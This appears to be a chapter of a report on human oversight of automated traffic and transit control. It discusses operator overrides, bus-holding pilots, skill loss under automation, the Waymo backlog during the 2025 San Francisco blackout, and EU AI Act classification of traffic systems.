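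Finally, managers can plant test cases, such as a recommendation based on the wrong ramp, and record whether operators notice. England's annual tests instead use recorded footage to check the radar, so they don't show how often operators classify an alert correctly. Morar's experiments used only planted cases and exposed a weakness that a log of accepted and rejected suggestions would not have revealed. The experiments show that planted cases can reveal problems in a laboratory, but not that they keep operators alert over months of real work.

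In a live control room, planted cases must never change a real sign or signal, and they should not arrive while operators are dealing with a serious crash. There also need to be enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If an operator catches nine out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82% to 95%. But an operator who sees 100 planted errors a year may watch more carefully than one who sees only real errors, so the score would apply only while the tests continued.

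## Overriding the system, and being obeyed

An operator who spots a bad recommendation still has to get a better one carried out. The rules must permit the override, the operator must be willing to make it, and the change must take effect on the street.

Permission to override is the easiest of these to write down. The Deccan Herald reports that adaptive signals in Bengaluru, India, have a manual mode that lets traffic police overrule the software for ambulances and VIP convoys. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* proposes a more elaborate scheme with three levels. A duty engineer could stop a control program for up to four hours if there was immediate danger. A municipal controller could pause it for up to 72 hours if it breached agreed limits on fairness, accessibility or service. A board that included community members could suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm was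 serious or persistent.

Operators' willingness to override the system depends on the person and on the job's incentives. Operators in San Diego often disregarded plans whose benefits looked trivial, while some of Morar's participants treated the computer's answer as final even when it matched their own. An operator who expects to be blamed for a failed override, but not for following the software, has a reason to let a doubtful plan run.

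Even a willing operator may not get through to anyone. In Washington, D.C., staff in the transit agency's communications centre could see buses bunching and could call the drivers by radio. But drivers had to stop and secure the bus before answering, so calls often went unanswered for a while, as Soza-Parra, Cats and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons and Evaluation of a Headway Control Experiment in Washington, D.C.*

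### When overriding helps

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. An operator corrects 60 of the 100 wrong ones but replaces 45 of the right ones with wrong ones. The number of right decisions rises to 900 + 60 − 45 = 915. If the operator replaces 90 right ones instead, the number falls to 870, which is worse than accepting every recommendation.

The second operator catches just as many errors as the first and leaves 90% of the good recommendations alone. That sounds careful, but there are nine times as many good recommendations as bad ones. Overriding raises the total only if

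(share of wrong recommendations corrected) / (share of right ones spoiled) > r / (1 − r)

where r is the software's reliability. At 90% reliability, the right-hand side is 9. The first operator scores 60/5 = 12 and the second 60/10 = 6. At 99% reliability, the threshold rises to 99, so an operator who corrects 60% of the errors can afford to spoil only about six of the 990 good recommendations. As software improves, its operators have to become choosier about when to step in.

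This arithmetic gives every mistake equal weight, but some traffic mistakes are more serious than others. If one of the 60 corrections kept drivers out of a flooded underpass, 870 right decisions might be better than 900.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on what is right. *Right-to-Override* includes a simulated grid of 16 junctions where the software was set to keep vehicles moving, and pedestrians waited a median of 90.4 seconds. Switching to a fixed plan with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses cut this to 55.9 seconds but added 6 seconds to the average vehicle's delay. Judged by the goal of keeping vehicles moving, the software had made no error. A preset limit on pedestrian waits triggered the switch, so the simulation tests the fallback plan, not human judgement about when to use it.

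People who override an algorithm can make better decisions than it would alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a hiring experiment in which participants judged engineering candidates and often overrode the algorithm correctly. With most designs of the advice, they did better than if they had always followed it, but with one design they did only as well. The task took about twelve minutes and did not involve traffic, but the result suggests that the value of overrides depends partly on what the software shows people.

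### Taking over the signals

Few studies measure how often operators override signal software, and even fewer measure the effect. In *How Bengaluru rewired its traffic signals to beat gridlock* (December 2025), Singh, the city's police commissioner, puts manual overrides at less than 5%, even in rush hours, but does not say what this is a percentage of. An earlier Deccan Herald report, from when the system covered 60 junctions, said the signals spent about 5% of the time in manual mode, mainly for VIPs and ambulances.

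Those overrides mostly served priorities that the software did not account for, so they are weak evidence of how often its ordinary timings were wrong. Bengaluru has since connected emergency vehicles to the signals by GPS, which gives them priority automatically. Overrides could therefore become rarer even if the timings don't improve. A low override rate could also mean that the police have stopped looking for mistakes.

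There is more evidence on police officers who take over a junction completely. Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) compared officers with vehicle-actuated signals at congested junctions in Israel and found that the officers got more traffic through, using long cycles that wasted less time on changeovers. *Manual Traffic Control for Planned Special Events and Emergencies* (Parr and Wolshon, 2015) reviews this and other research. In a 1988 study in Bangkok, police did better than fixed-time signals at a single overloaded junction, but along a road with four linked junctions, coordinated signals cut travel time by 21% compared with police control. The road still needed human intervention after major incidents. In Brisbane, a researcher who watched one officer for an hour at a junction with spare capacity could not show that the officer did better than a signal would have.

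These results are fairly consistent with each other. An officer can see that a queue needs a longer green than the controller's maximum allows, but will find it hard to coordinate with officers at the next three junctions. The samples are small, though, and most of the comparisons are with fixed-time signals.

Parr and Wolshon's own study is larger and less favourable to the police. They recorded more than 320 hours of traffic around sports events in Louisiana and Florida, including about 26 hours in which officers directed it. They used the video to build a model that predicts, second by second, whether an officer will change the lights, based on which direction has green, for how long, and whether gaps have appeared in the traffic. They used the model to control simulated junctions and compared it with actuated signals.

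The actuated signals did better on nearly every measure. On one match day near Louisiana State University's stadium, the average delay was 42.1 seconds under the simulated officer and 11.7 seconds under the actuated signal. The officer held the main road's green for an average of 218 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the signal. But at the busiest junction, in Florida, the delays were almost equal (58.0 and 56.9 seconds), and vehicles stopped less often under the officer.

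The equipment is part of the explanation. The officers used a hand control that moves the signal to its next phase but cannot skip one, so they had to give green to empty lanes, which the actuated signals did not have to do. Parr and Wolshon recommend letting officers skip phases too. The simulation may also be unfair to the police, because its traffic volumes came from counts of vehicles that had got through the junction, which could understate the queues. A model based only on green times and gaps would also fail to account for an officer holding cars back because the road ahead was full.

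### Software trained on a person's choices

If people handle some congested junctions well, software might learn from them. Box (2014), in *Supervised learning from human performance at the computationally hard problem*, turned a traffic simulation into a computer game. The game paused every ten simulated seconds so the player could choose which traffic should get a green light. A neural network then learned to make the choices this player had made in similar traffic. Box used a single player, already known to be good at the game, who played six half-hour games for each road layout, which took 45 minutes at four times normal speed.

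Box compared the human-trained controller with two established British systems that use the same kind of data from detectors in the road. At a T-junction, the average delay was 21.5 seconds with the human-trained controller and 24.0 with MOVA, a system for single junctions. On a network of three junctions, the average delay was 33.3 seconds with the human-trained controller and 49.8 with SCOOT. The player did even better when controlling the lights directly.

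In a further comparison, the software received every vehicle's position and speed. On the three-junction network, the human-trained controller's delay fell to 25.4 seconds, while a controller with the same neural network that had learned by trial and error reached 27.2. Better data therefore reduced the delay by about eight seconds, and learning from a human example instead of by trial and error reduced it by about two. However, the human-trained controller needed only 3 hours of simulated traffic for training, compared with 780 for the other.

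Box suggested using human-trained routines only in particular situations, such as very heavy traffic, rather than replacing SCOOT. The established systems may follow safety constraints that the game left out, players sometimes pressed the wrong button, and nobody could guarantee how the controller would behave in traffic unlike anything in the games.

Most research since has used reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, such controllers often outperform fixed-time signals in tests, but researchers less often compare them with the adaptive systems that cities use. Box's comparisons were stricter in this respect. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, from 2026, adds a comparison with actuated control, but only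 at one simulated junction with no neighbours. Coventry's controller has run on real streets since 2023, but moving controllers out of simulation is still a research problem, for which *Sim2Signal* (2026) provides a set of benchmarks.

### Holding buses in Chicago

Holding a bus, unlike changing a signal, requires the driver's agreement. The best evidence on what happens between a system's recommendation and the driver's response comes from two pilots with the Chicago Transit Authority, described by Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025) in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*. As far as they know, this was the first use of reinforcement learning in the live control of buses.

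The aim was to even out the headways, meaning the time gaps between buses. If passengers arrive at random, their average wait is

average wait = (H / 2) × (1 + (σ / H)²)

where H is the average headway and σ is its standard deviation. With a bus exactly every 8 minutes, the average wait is 4 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 4 and 12 minutes, the same number of buses gives an average wait of 5 minutes, because more people arrive during the long gaps.

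When a bus reaches a control point, the learned model takes in the gap to the bus ahead, the predicted gap to the bus behind, and the gap in front of the bus ahead. It also uses the bus's position on the route and estimates of how many people are on board and how many are getting on. These estimates come from past averages and the current gap, because live passenger counts are not usually available. A neural network estimates the benefit of each possible hold, in steps of 30 seconds, and the software recommends the hold with the highest estimate. During training in a simulator, the model earned points for saving passengers' waiting time and lost points for making people wait or ride longer.

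Rodriguez and colleagues expected some disobedience, so they had their simulated drivers wait for a random 50% to 100% of each hold. Real drivers were less cooperative than the simulated ones.

**Limits and a backup rule.** The software recommended no hold if the bus was already due to leave more than five minutes late. At the terminal used in the first pilot, it could also send buses out up to four minutes early. A second recommendation came from a much simpler rule:

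hold = (gap to the bus behind − gap to the bus ahead) / 2, or zero if this is negative

When the model's recommendation looked wrong, supervisors could use a simpler rule that evens out the gaps between buses. Under this rule, a bus that is 4 minutes behind one bus and 10 minutes ahead of the next should wait 3 minutes, which makes both gaps 7 minutes. The rule ignores how many people are on board, but it needs little data, and a supervisor can check it mentally.

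A bus supervisor saw the recommendations in a phone or tablet app, told the driver how long to wait, and then pressed "confirm". The app recorded the time and recalculated the recommendations for the following buses. It was therefore a decision-support tool, and in practice the driver could override both the software and the supervisor by leaving when they liked, even after an instruction.

The first pilot covered rush hours on route 81 for one week in October 2022. Staff shortages were forcing the agency to cancel 15% to 25% of the route's daily trips. An extra supervisor at the terminal gave drivers their departure times, and garage clerks entered cancelled trips in the app. Of 158 trips, 80 received an adjusted departure time, and 28 of those (35%) left within 45 seconds of it.

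The second pilot ran on route 66 from 2 to 6 p.m. for two weeks in November 2023. Two supervisors met westbound buses at stops near rail stations because they had no direct radio link to the drivers. They gave 174 holding instructions, and drivers followed 99 of them (56.9%).

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day in the hours studied | 20.7 before, 21.2 during | 20.9 before, 22.2 during | 43.3 before, 41.7 during |
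| Average wait in minutes | 7.25 before, 6.62 during | 8.28 before, 6.63 during | 5.13 before, 4.83 during |
| Change in wait | −8.7% | −19.9% | −5.8% |

The two compliance rates are not directly comparable. On route 81, a driver counted as complying only by leaving close to an exact time. On route 66, an instruction counted as followed if the bus stood at the stop unusually long for the number of people getting on and off. A driver who waited for only part of the hold could pass that test. "Unusually long" meant longer than 90% of the stops without an instruction, so about one in ten ordinary stops would also have passed.

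### How much the holding achieved

Waits on route 81 fell by up to a fifth even though only 28 of 158 trips left at a newly assigned time. Partial obedience may be one reason. A driver who was told to leave four minutes early and left two minutes early failed the 45-second test but still helped to fill a gap. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite a 2015 simulation by Phillips and colleagues in which holding buses achieved 88% of its possible benefit when each bus had only a 50% chance of complying.

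Other changes probably contributed. Rodriguez and colleagues compared each pilot with the two weeks before it, and more buses ran on route 81 during its pilot, especially in the afternoon. Before the pilot, the afternoon supervisor had also been less effective than the morning one, which left more room for improvement. To separate out the effect of the extra buses, the researchers compared days with similar numbers of trips. Afternoon waits were 6 to 7 minutes on every pilot day, compared with 7 to 9 minutes before. This supports the case for holding, but the pilot lasted only five days and had an additional supervisor throughout. A supervisor with no app but only one route to look after might have achieved some of the gain.

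The improvement on Route 66 was smaller, but the evidence for it is better. Fewer buses ran during the pilot, so extra service cannot explain the shorter waits. Waits did not improve at stops before the first holding point, but they were shorter after the holding points and stayed shorter for the rest of the route. A general change, such as lighter traffic that fortnight, would be less likely to produce this pattern.

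Washington's experiment lasted longer. The agency trained drivers and supervisors to manage headways, stationed supervisors along two routes and gave them tablets showing live bus positions. Soza-Parra and colleagues compared April 2017 with April 2018, about six months after the experiment began, and found that excess waiting, the waiting caused by uneven gaps between buses, fell 26%. Southbound buses became less regular between 6 and 7 a.m. and between 10 and 11 p.m., when no supervisors were managing the gaps. The agency also kept a few spare buses near the route to fill gaps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the supervisors' instructions alone.

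These results required staff time in both cities. Washington needed seven full-time posts for one corridor and had abandoned similar efforts earlier in the decade for lack of resources. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that Chicago would not need dedicated supervisors once staff were used to the app, but the pilots did not test this.

### When drivers don't comply

On route 81, the further an instruction was from the timetable, the fewer drivers followed it. Those who did not comply tended to leave closer to the scheduled time. An earlier trial on a Boston light-rail line found the same. The Chicago agency had told drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but a week's exemption may have had little effect on drivers who had been judged on punctuality for years. Some drivers also thought that leaving late would shorten their break at the other end of the route.

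In both pilots, drivers on non-compliant trips had more seniority. This agrees with a survey in Santiago, Chile, in which experienced drivers reported following such instructions less often. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that senior drivers may be more confident that they can correct delays themselves. But they warn of selection bias, since junior drivers may more often run into the kinds of delay that call for instructions. The pilots did not test whether the senior drivers' own decisions were any better.

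In the simulation by Phillips and colleagues, random refusals did little harm, but performance dropped substantially when certain buses never complied. Real drivers may be closer to the second case. In the thesis *Using real-time data to improve reliability on high-frequency transit services*, Maltzan found that a minority of Boston drivers accounted for a large share of the early and late departures from terminals.

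A driver may also refuse for a good reason. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a driver who will not wait at a stop because the bus would block traffic. The driver knows about the cars behind the bus, which the model's inputs don't include, so the agency should reconsider holding buses at that stop. Some of route 66's holding points were just before traffic lights, where a driver who waited for the full hold might get stuck at red for another cycle. Leaving a little early there could reflect either good judgment or impatience.

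The pattern of refusals can help tell these apart. If many drivers refuse at one stop but comply elsewhere, the stop is probably unsuitable. If one driver refuses everywhere while colleagues on the same route comply, the driver may need training or a conversation with a supervisor. If nearly everyone refuses instructions that conflict with the timetable, the agency is probably giving drivers incompatible orders. Washington dealt with this by changing its performance measure on the two routes from punctuality to the gaps between buses.

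Supervisors also used their own knowledge. On route 66, they turned eight badly delayed eastbound buses around before the end of the line so the buses could start their next trips on time. The app did not recommend this, but it showed the supervisors which buses were late. Most of the eight ended up fairly evenly spaced, though a few passengers had to get off and wait for the next bus. Eight cases are too few to measure the overall benefit.

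### What an override log must record

The "confirm" button in Chicago's app usefully recorded that a supervisor had given an instruction, but not whether the driver had followed it. The researchers needed records of when the buses left to discover that many drivers had not. Judged by the button alone, all 80 adjusted departures on route 81 would have looked like successes. Neither record showed why a driver had refused.

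*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs together with descriptions of how people interpreted and used them. In air traffic control, as Gaube and colleagues note, systems log every action by a controller, including conversations with pilots. For traffic management, a useful log would contain at least the following:

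| Record | What it lets a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, the data behind it and the software version | Whether the software was wrong, given what it had to work with |
| Who overrode it, when, and what they chose instead | Whether some people or shifts override far more than others |
| The reason | Whether the cause was an ambulance, a faulty sensor or a difference of opinion |
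| When the instruction reached the driver, officer or other agency | Whether it arrived too late to be useful |
| What the vehicle, signal or sign then did | Whether anyone carried out the override |
| When the override ended, and what happened to traffic | Whether somebody forgot to restore normal operation, and whether the override helped |

The reason is the hardest of these to collect. Morar's participants took about 50% longer over each decision when they had to select a reason. An operator in the middle of an incident could choose from a few categories and add details afterwards. The categories should include "not sure", because an operator who has to pick a definite reason may pick whichever comes first.

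After a serious override, the review template in *Right-to-Override* also covers which groups of people the problem affected, whether its causes were technical, organisational or in the data, and whether anyone has completed the promised repairs.

A log also has to include the recommendations that people accepted. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the first operator made 105 overrides, 60 good and 45 bad. A log of overrides alone would omit the 40 wrong recommendations that the operator accepted. A reviewer who checked 100 of the 895 accepted recommendations at random would expect to find four or five of them.

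Judging an override takes care because nobody can observe what traffic would have done without it. A reviewer can compare similar incidents or run a simulation, but should judge the operator on the information available at the time. An operator who rejects a diversion because a camera shows smoke has made a reasonable decision, even if the smoke turns out to be harmless.

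## Taking over when the system fails

When an operator overrides one recommendation, the rest of the system keeps running as usual. If the system fails, the operator also has to do the software's work, perhaps after years of rarely doing it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the operator's job harder just when it matters most. The argument was mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and it rests on three premises:

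1. Automation takes the routine work. Operators keep whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.
2. Skill depends on practice.
3. Failures hand the operator the hardest cases, because by then something unusual has usually gone wrong.

If all three are true, operators get less practice as the software improves, and then face harder work when it stops. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

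The second premise covers both physical skill and knowledge. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, and classroom teaching without practice does little to maintain it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would not have.

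People who only monitor also lack an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that much time.

### A diversion plan from scratch

Suppose ten operators in a traffic management centre deal with 100 diversions a year. Without software, each operator writes ten plans a year. If software writes 95 of the 100, each operator writes one plan every two years on average. That plan will probably be for something the software could not handle, such as a flood that has closed three roads at once.

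By the time the system fails, the operator may have forgotten which avenue has a low bridge, or whom to call about that avenue's signals. Retiming signals by hand is also easy to get wrong. A longer green light may take several cycles to visibly affect the queue, and an out-of-practice operator may make a second change before the first has taken effect.

Reviewing the software's plans gives operators some practice, as it did in Dallas, where they could later choose plans without the software. But choosing a plan from a library is easier than inventing one.

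Lost skill also costs time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a "last time to decide", which comes from power grids:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs

If a queue will reach a tunnel at 5:10 p.m., a practised operator who needs 10 minutes to set up a diversion must start by 5:00. A less practised operator who needs 25 minutes must start by 4:45, possibly before anyone knows that the software has failed.

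### Six signallers in a simulator

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested the effects of automation on six professional rail signallers from a large London signal box. All had worked there for at least five years. Staff shortages kept the researchers from recruiting more.

The signallers used a training simulator of an area they knew from work. In one session they set every route by hand. In another they could use preset routes, which sent every arriving train along the same path until the signaller cancelled the route. In the third, automatic route setting chose the routes and resolved conflicts between trains. The order of the sessions varied between signallers.

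Each session lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their own workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, the simulator scored the whole session against the timetable, and an observer recorded what the signaller was doing.

| | Manual | Preset routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
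| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Average performance score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Variation in scores (standard deviation) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Perceived workload fell as automation rose, even during the disruption. Signallers found the disruption with automatic route setting less demanding than normal operation with manual control. Their scores also varied least at the highest level of automation. However, average scores did not differ statistically significantly between preset routes and automatic route setting, and two of the six signallers did better with preset routes.

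These results partly contradict the pessimistic view and the researchers' own earlier work. *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) drew on interviews with ten users of automatic route setting. It found that the system had reduced signallers' physical work but may have added mental work, because signallers had to anticipate what the software would do. It also found no reduction in workload during disruption.

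Some details of the experiment fit the interviews better. When the platform closed, workload more than doubled with automatic route setting, rising by 1.9 points, compared with about 1.1 in the other two conditions. The researchers suggest that signallers had to make an effort to get back into the task.

Signallers also spent several times longer placing "reminders" when automatic route setting was on. A reminder blocks a signal or piece of track so that nobody can set a route over it. It is meant for safety, but signallers also used it to stop the software from making choices they did not want.

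### What half an hour leaves out

The automation never failed in this experiment. It kept setting routes for trains away from the closed platform, which is probably one reason it helped. The results show that working software can make a disruption easier to manage, but they do not show how well signallers cope when the software stops, the situation that worried Bainbridge.

A half-hour session also cannot detect skill lost over years. The six signallers were experts, and signallers use the same simulator to refresh their skills. Someone who joined after automation and had rarely set routes by hand might do much worse. Researchers could test this by switching the software off without warning and comparing signallers with different amounts of recent manual practice.

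The researchers also did not measure situation awareness, the ability to know what is going on, understand it, and anticipate what will happen next. They had no validated way to measure it in rail signalling. With automatic route setting, signallers spent an average of about six minutes of each 15-minute half leaning back and watching the screens, compared with less than half a minute when they worked by hand. Posture alone cannot show whether they were saving their energy or losing track of the trains.

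The performance score covered normal and disrupted running together, so it cannot show how well anyone handled the closure. Some of the gap between manual and automatic working may simply reflect the time it takes to set routes by hand. The researchers also kept phone calls to a minimum and avoided situations that called for special rules, though real disruptions often involve many of both.

A European project has since looked at trains that drive themselves while a driver stays in the cab. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) expect these drivers to face more boredom and fatigue, and to lose skills such as controlling speed and knowing the route. They write that automation may prevent many ordinary errors but make rare, serious ones more likely when a driver suddenly has to act after a long time inactive. Drivers who trained for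 automatic running but mostly drive by hand may also forget how to use the automation.

These warnings come from earlier studies, expert judgement and an analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden. The project makes skill loss more plausible but does not show how fast it happens, because it did not follow drivers for years to measure the loss.

The project also ran a simulation in the Netherlands with a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. The controllers' workload rose because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing software and procedures. Automation had made the London signallers' own task easier, but here automating one person's job made other people's jobs harder. A city that automates diversions should therefore check how this affects the workload of bus supervisors and the police.

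### Why requests arrive all at once

Even skilled operators can be overwhelmed if too many requests arrive at once. If ten operators each take five minutes to clear a request, together they can handle 120 an hour. On a normal day with 60 requests an hour, they are busy half the time. If an outage produces 400 requests in the first hour, 280 are still waiting at the end of it.

If those requests arrive evenly, one that comes in after half an hour has 140 ahead of it and waits 70 minutes. Even if no more arrive after the first hour, the operators need another two hours and 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

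Ordinary problems are mostly independent, since a stalled van in one suburb does not break a detector in another. But a power cut or a software fault affects hundreds of places at once, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many people a control room needs.

| Change | Requests that reach people | Cleared in the first hour | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 120 | 280 |
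| Twice as many operators | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Half the time per request | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Software settles three in four requests | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Keeping up with all 400 would take 34 operators. Letting software settle most of the requests works far better in this example, but it may not be safe, because the software passed those cases to a person for a reason.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

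A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and the police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

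Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the others. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

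The filing does not give the number of requests or of remote assistants on duty that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were usually on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, which may be plenty when cars seldom ask for help. If 829 cars asked at once, each assistant would have about 12 requests to answer.

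*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the effect on emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The backlog at Waymo took up dispatchers' time while they were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

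The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes its records miss many more, but says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city had records of at least four.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because stopping to ask is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it together can block a city. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that the cars also got in each other's way. Staff may have needed to free them in a particular order rather than answer each request separately.

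Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. These changes should help in another power cut but may do little in a different kind of emergency. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

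Driverless taxis are not a traffic management system, but a control room whose software passes doubtful cases to a person could face the same kind of surge.

### A green light with a train ahead

Some failures produce no requests. Rail Engineer describes one from 2008, after engineers had renewed the signalling at Milton Keynes in England. A driver waiting to leave the station saw the signal briefly turn green while another train was visible in the section ahead. The interlocking should make this impossible, but it failed because some of its data was missing. The designer, the design checker and the tester had all overlooked the omission.

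A backup helps with such a fault only if someone or something detects it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because control software can hide a problem by compensating for it. For example, if a parked lorry narrows a road, adaptive signals might lengthen the green a little in each cycle and keep the queue steady. The operator might notice nothing until the green reaches its maximum and the queue suddenly grows.

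### What readiness takes

Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, while a person can deal with slower ones. At a junction, the conflict monitor automatically switches the lights to flashing red. If the central computer fails, junctions can continue on local timings or a fixed plan.

A fallback that works at one junction may not work at 500. Flashing red signals move less traffic than normal ones, so cities should simulate the fallback across a whole district, assuming police can direct traffic at only some of the junctions. They should also plan for communications to fail. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals.

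No city is likely to pay 24 extra operators to sit idle in case 400 requests arrive at once. It could train signal engineers and other staff to help, but they would take time to arrive. If 24 of them joined the ten operators after 45 minutes, those 24 would clear 72 requests by the end of the first hour, leaving 208 waiting. The control room therefore also needs to rank requests, so that operators deal with an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car before 140 minor problems.

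San Francisco has asked state regulators to require driverless car companies to write emergency plans and test them with the city in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. A drill that summer might have led Waymo to fix the hotline before December.

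In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says he wants regulators to go further and demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Because no drill can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge recommended practising general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses, and thought that even a very simple simulator could teach the basics.

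**Periods of manual working.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. In a traffic management centre, each operator could write one diversion plan a week, for a minor or recorded incident, before looking at the software's version. Each would then write about 45 plans a year instead of one every two years. Comparing the two versions could also reveal mistakes in the software.

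Training cannot make up for poor design. Slides from a talk on rail automation, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2019), argue that training only masks a badly designed system. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that training and procedures can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. If operators need 20 steps to put a district on a fixed plan, a single button would probably help more than another training day.

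A rule has to specify who declares that the system has failed, and that person has to do so early. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service too late, at 5:55 p.m. Reports about driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because cars already on the street still had to get out of the way.

A control room could require the shift supervisor to declare a failure once 20 requests are waiting or any request has waited ten minutes. In the example with 400 requests, the queue would reach 20 in less than five minutes. If the supervisor did not respond within two minutes, the most senior operator would decide. Whoever declares the failure should tell everyone which tasks the software is still doing. Otherwise, two people may retime the same junction while nobody looks after the next one. The rule should also specify who decides when to switch the software back on.

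## Legal duties and blame

A control room can set its own rules for who declares a failure and who takes over. The law may add other duties, and it affects who is held responsible for the result.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic (Annex III). The rules place duties on the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, and on the deployer, here the road authority that uses it, but none on the individual operator on shift.

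### What counts as a safety component

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act's definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only to improve efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

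The provider determines the intended purpose, so a supplier could describe a signal controller as a tool for cutting delay. But the controller could still qualify because of the danger its failure would cause.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover traffic, but the available version is a draft from May 2026, before the definition of a safety component changed. The draft requires that a safety component directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which is narrower than the new definition. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission notes in its companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission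 plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Four systems show how the test might work:

| System | Main purpose | What a failure could cause | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion forecast shown to operators | Efficiency | Preparations for the wrong queue | Probably not |
| Adaptive signals | Efficiency, within safety limits | Gridlock, delayed ambulances, crashes | Probably |
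| Incident alarm | Finding crashes and breakdowns | A stopped car that nobody protects | Unclear |
| Bus-holding adviser | Even gaps between buses | Longer waits | Probably not |

The Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk category any traffic analysis that does not directly trigger changes. This exclusion would cover a forecast on an operator's screen, but not one that sets the signals.

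The draft lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but allows assessors to consider backup systems that would prevent the harm. Suppliers would have a fairly weak objection to the listing if they cited a conflict monitor as such a backup, because it prevents conflicting greens but not traffic jams that delay ambulances.

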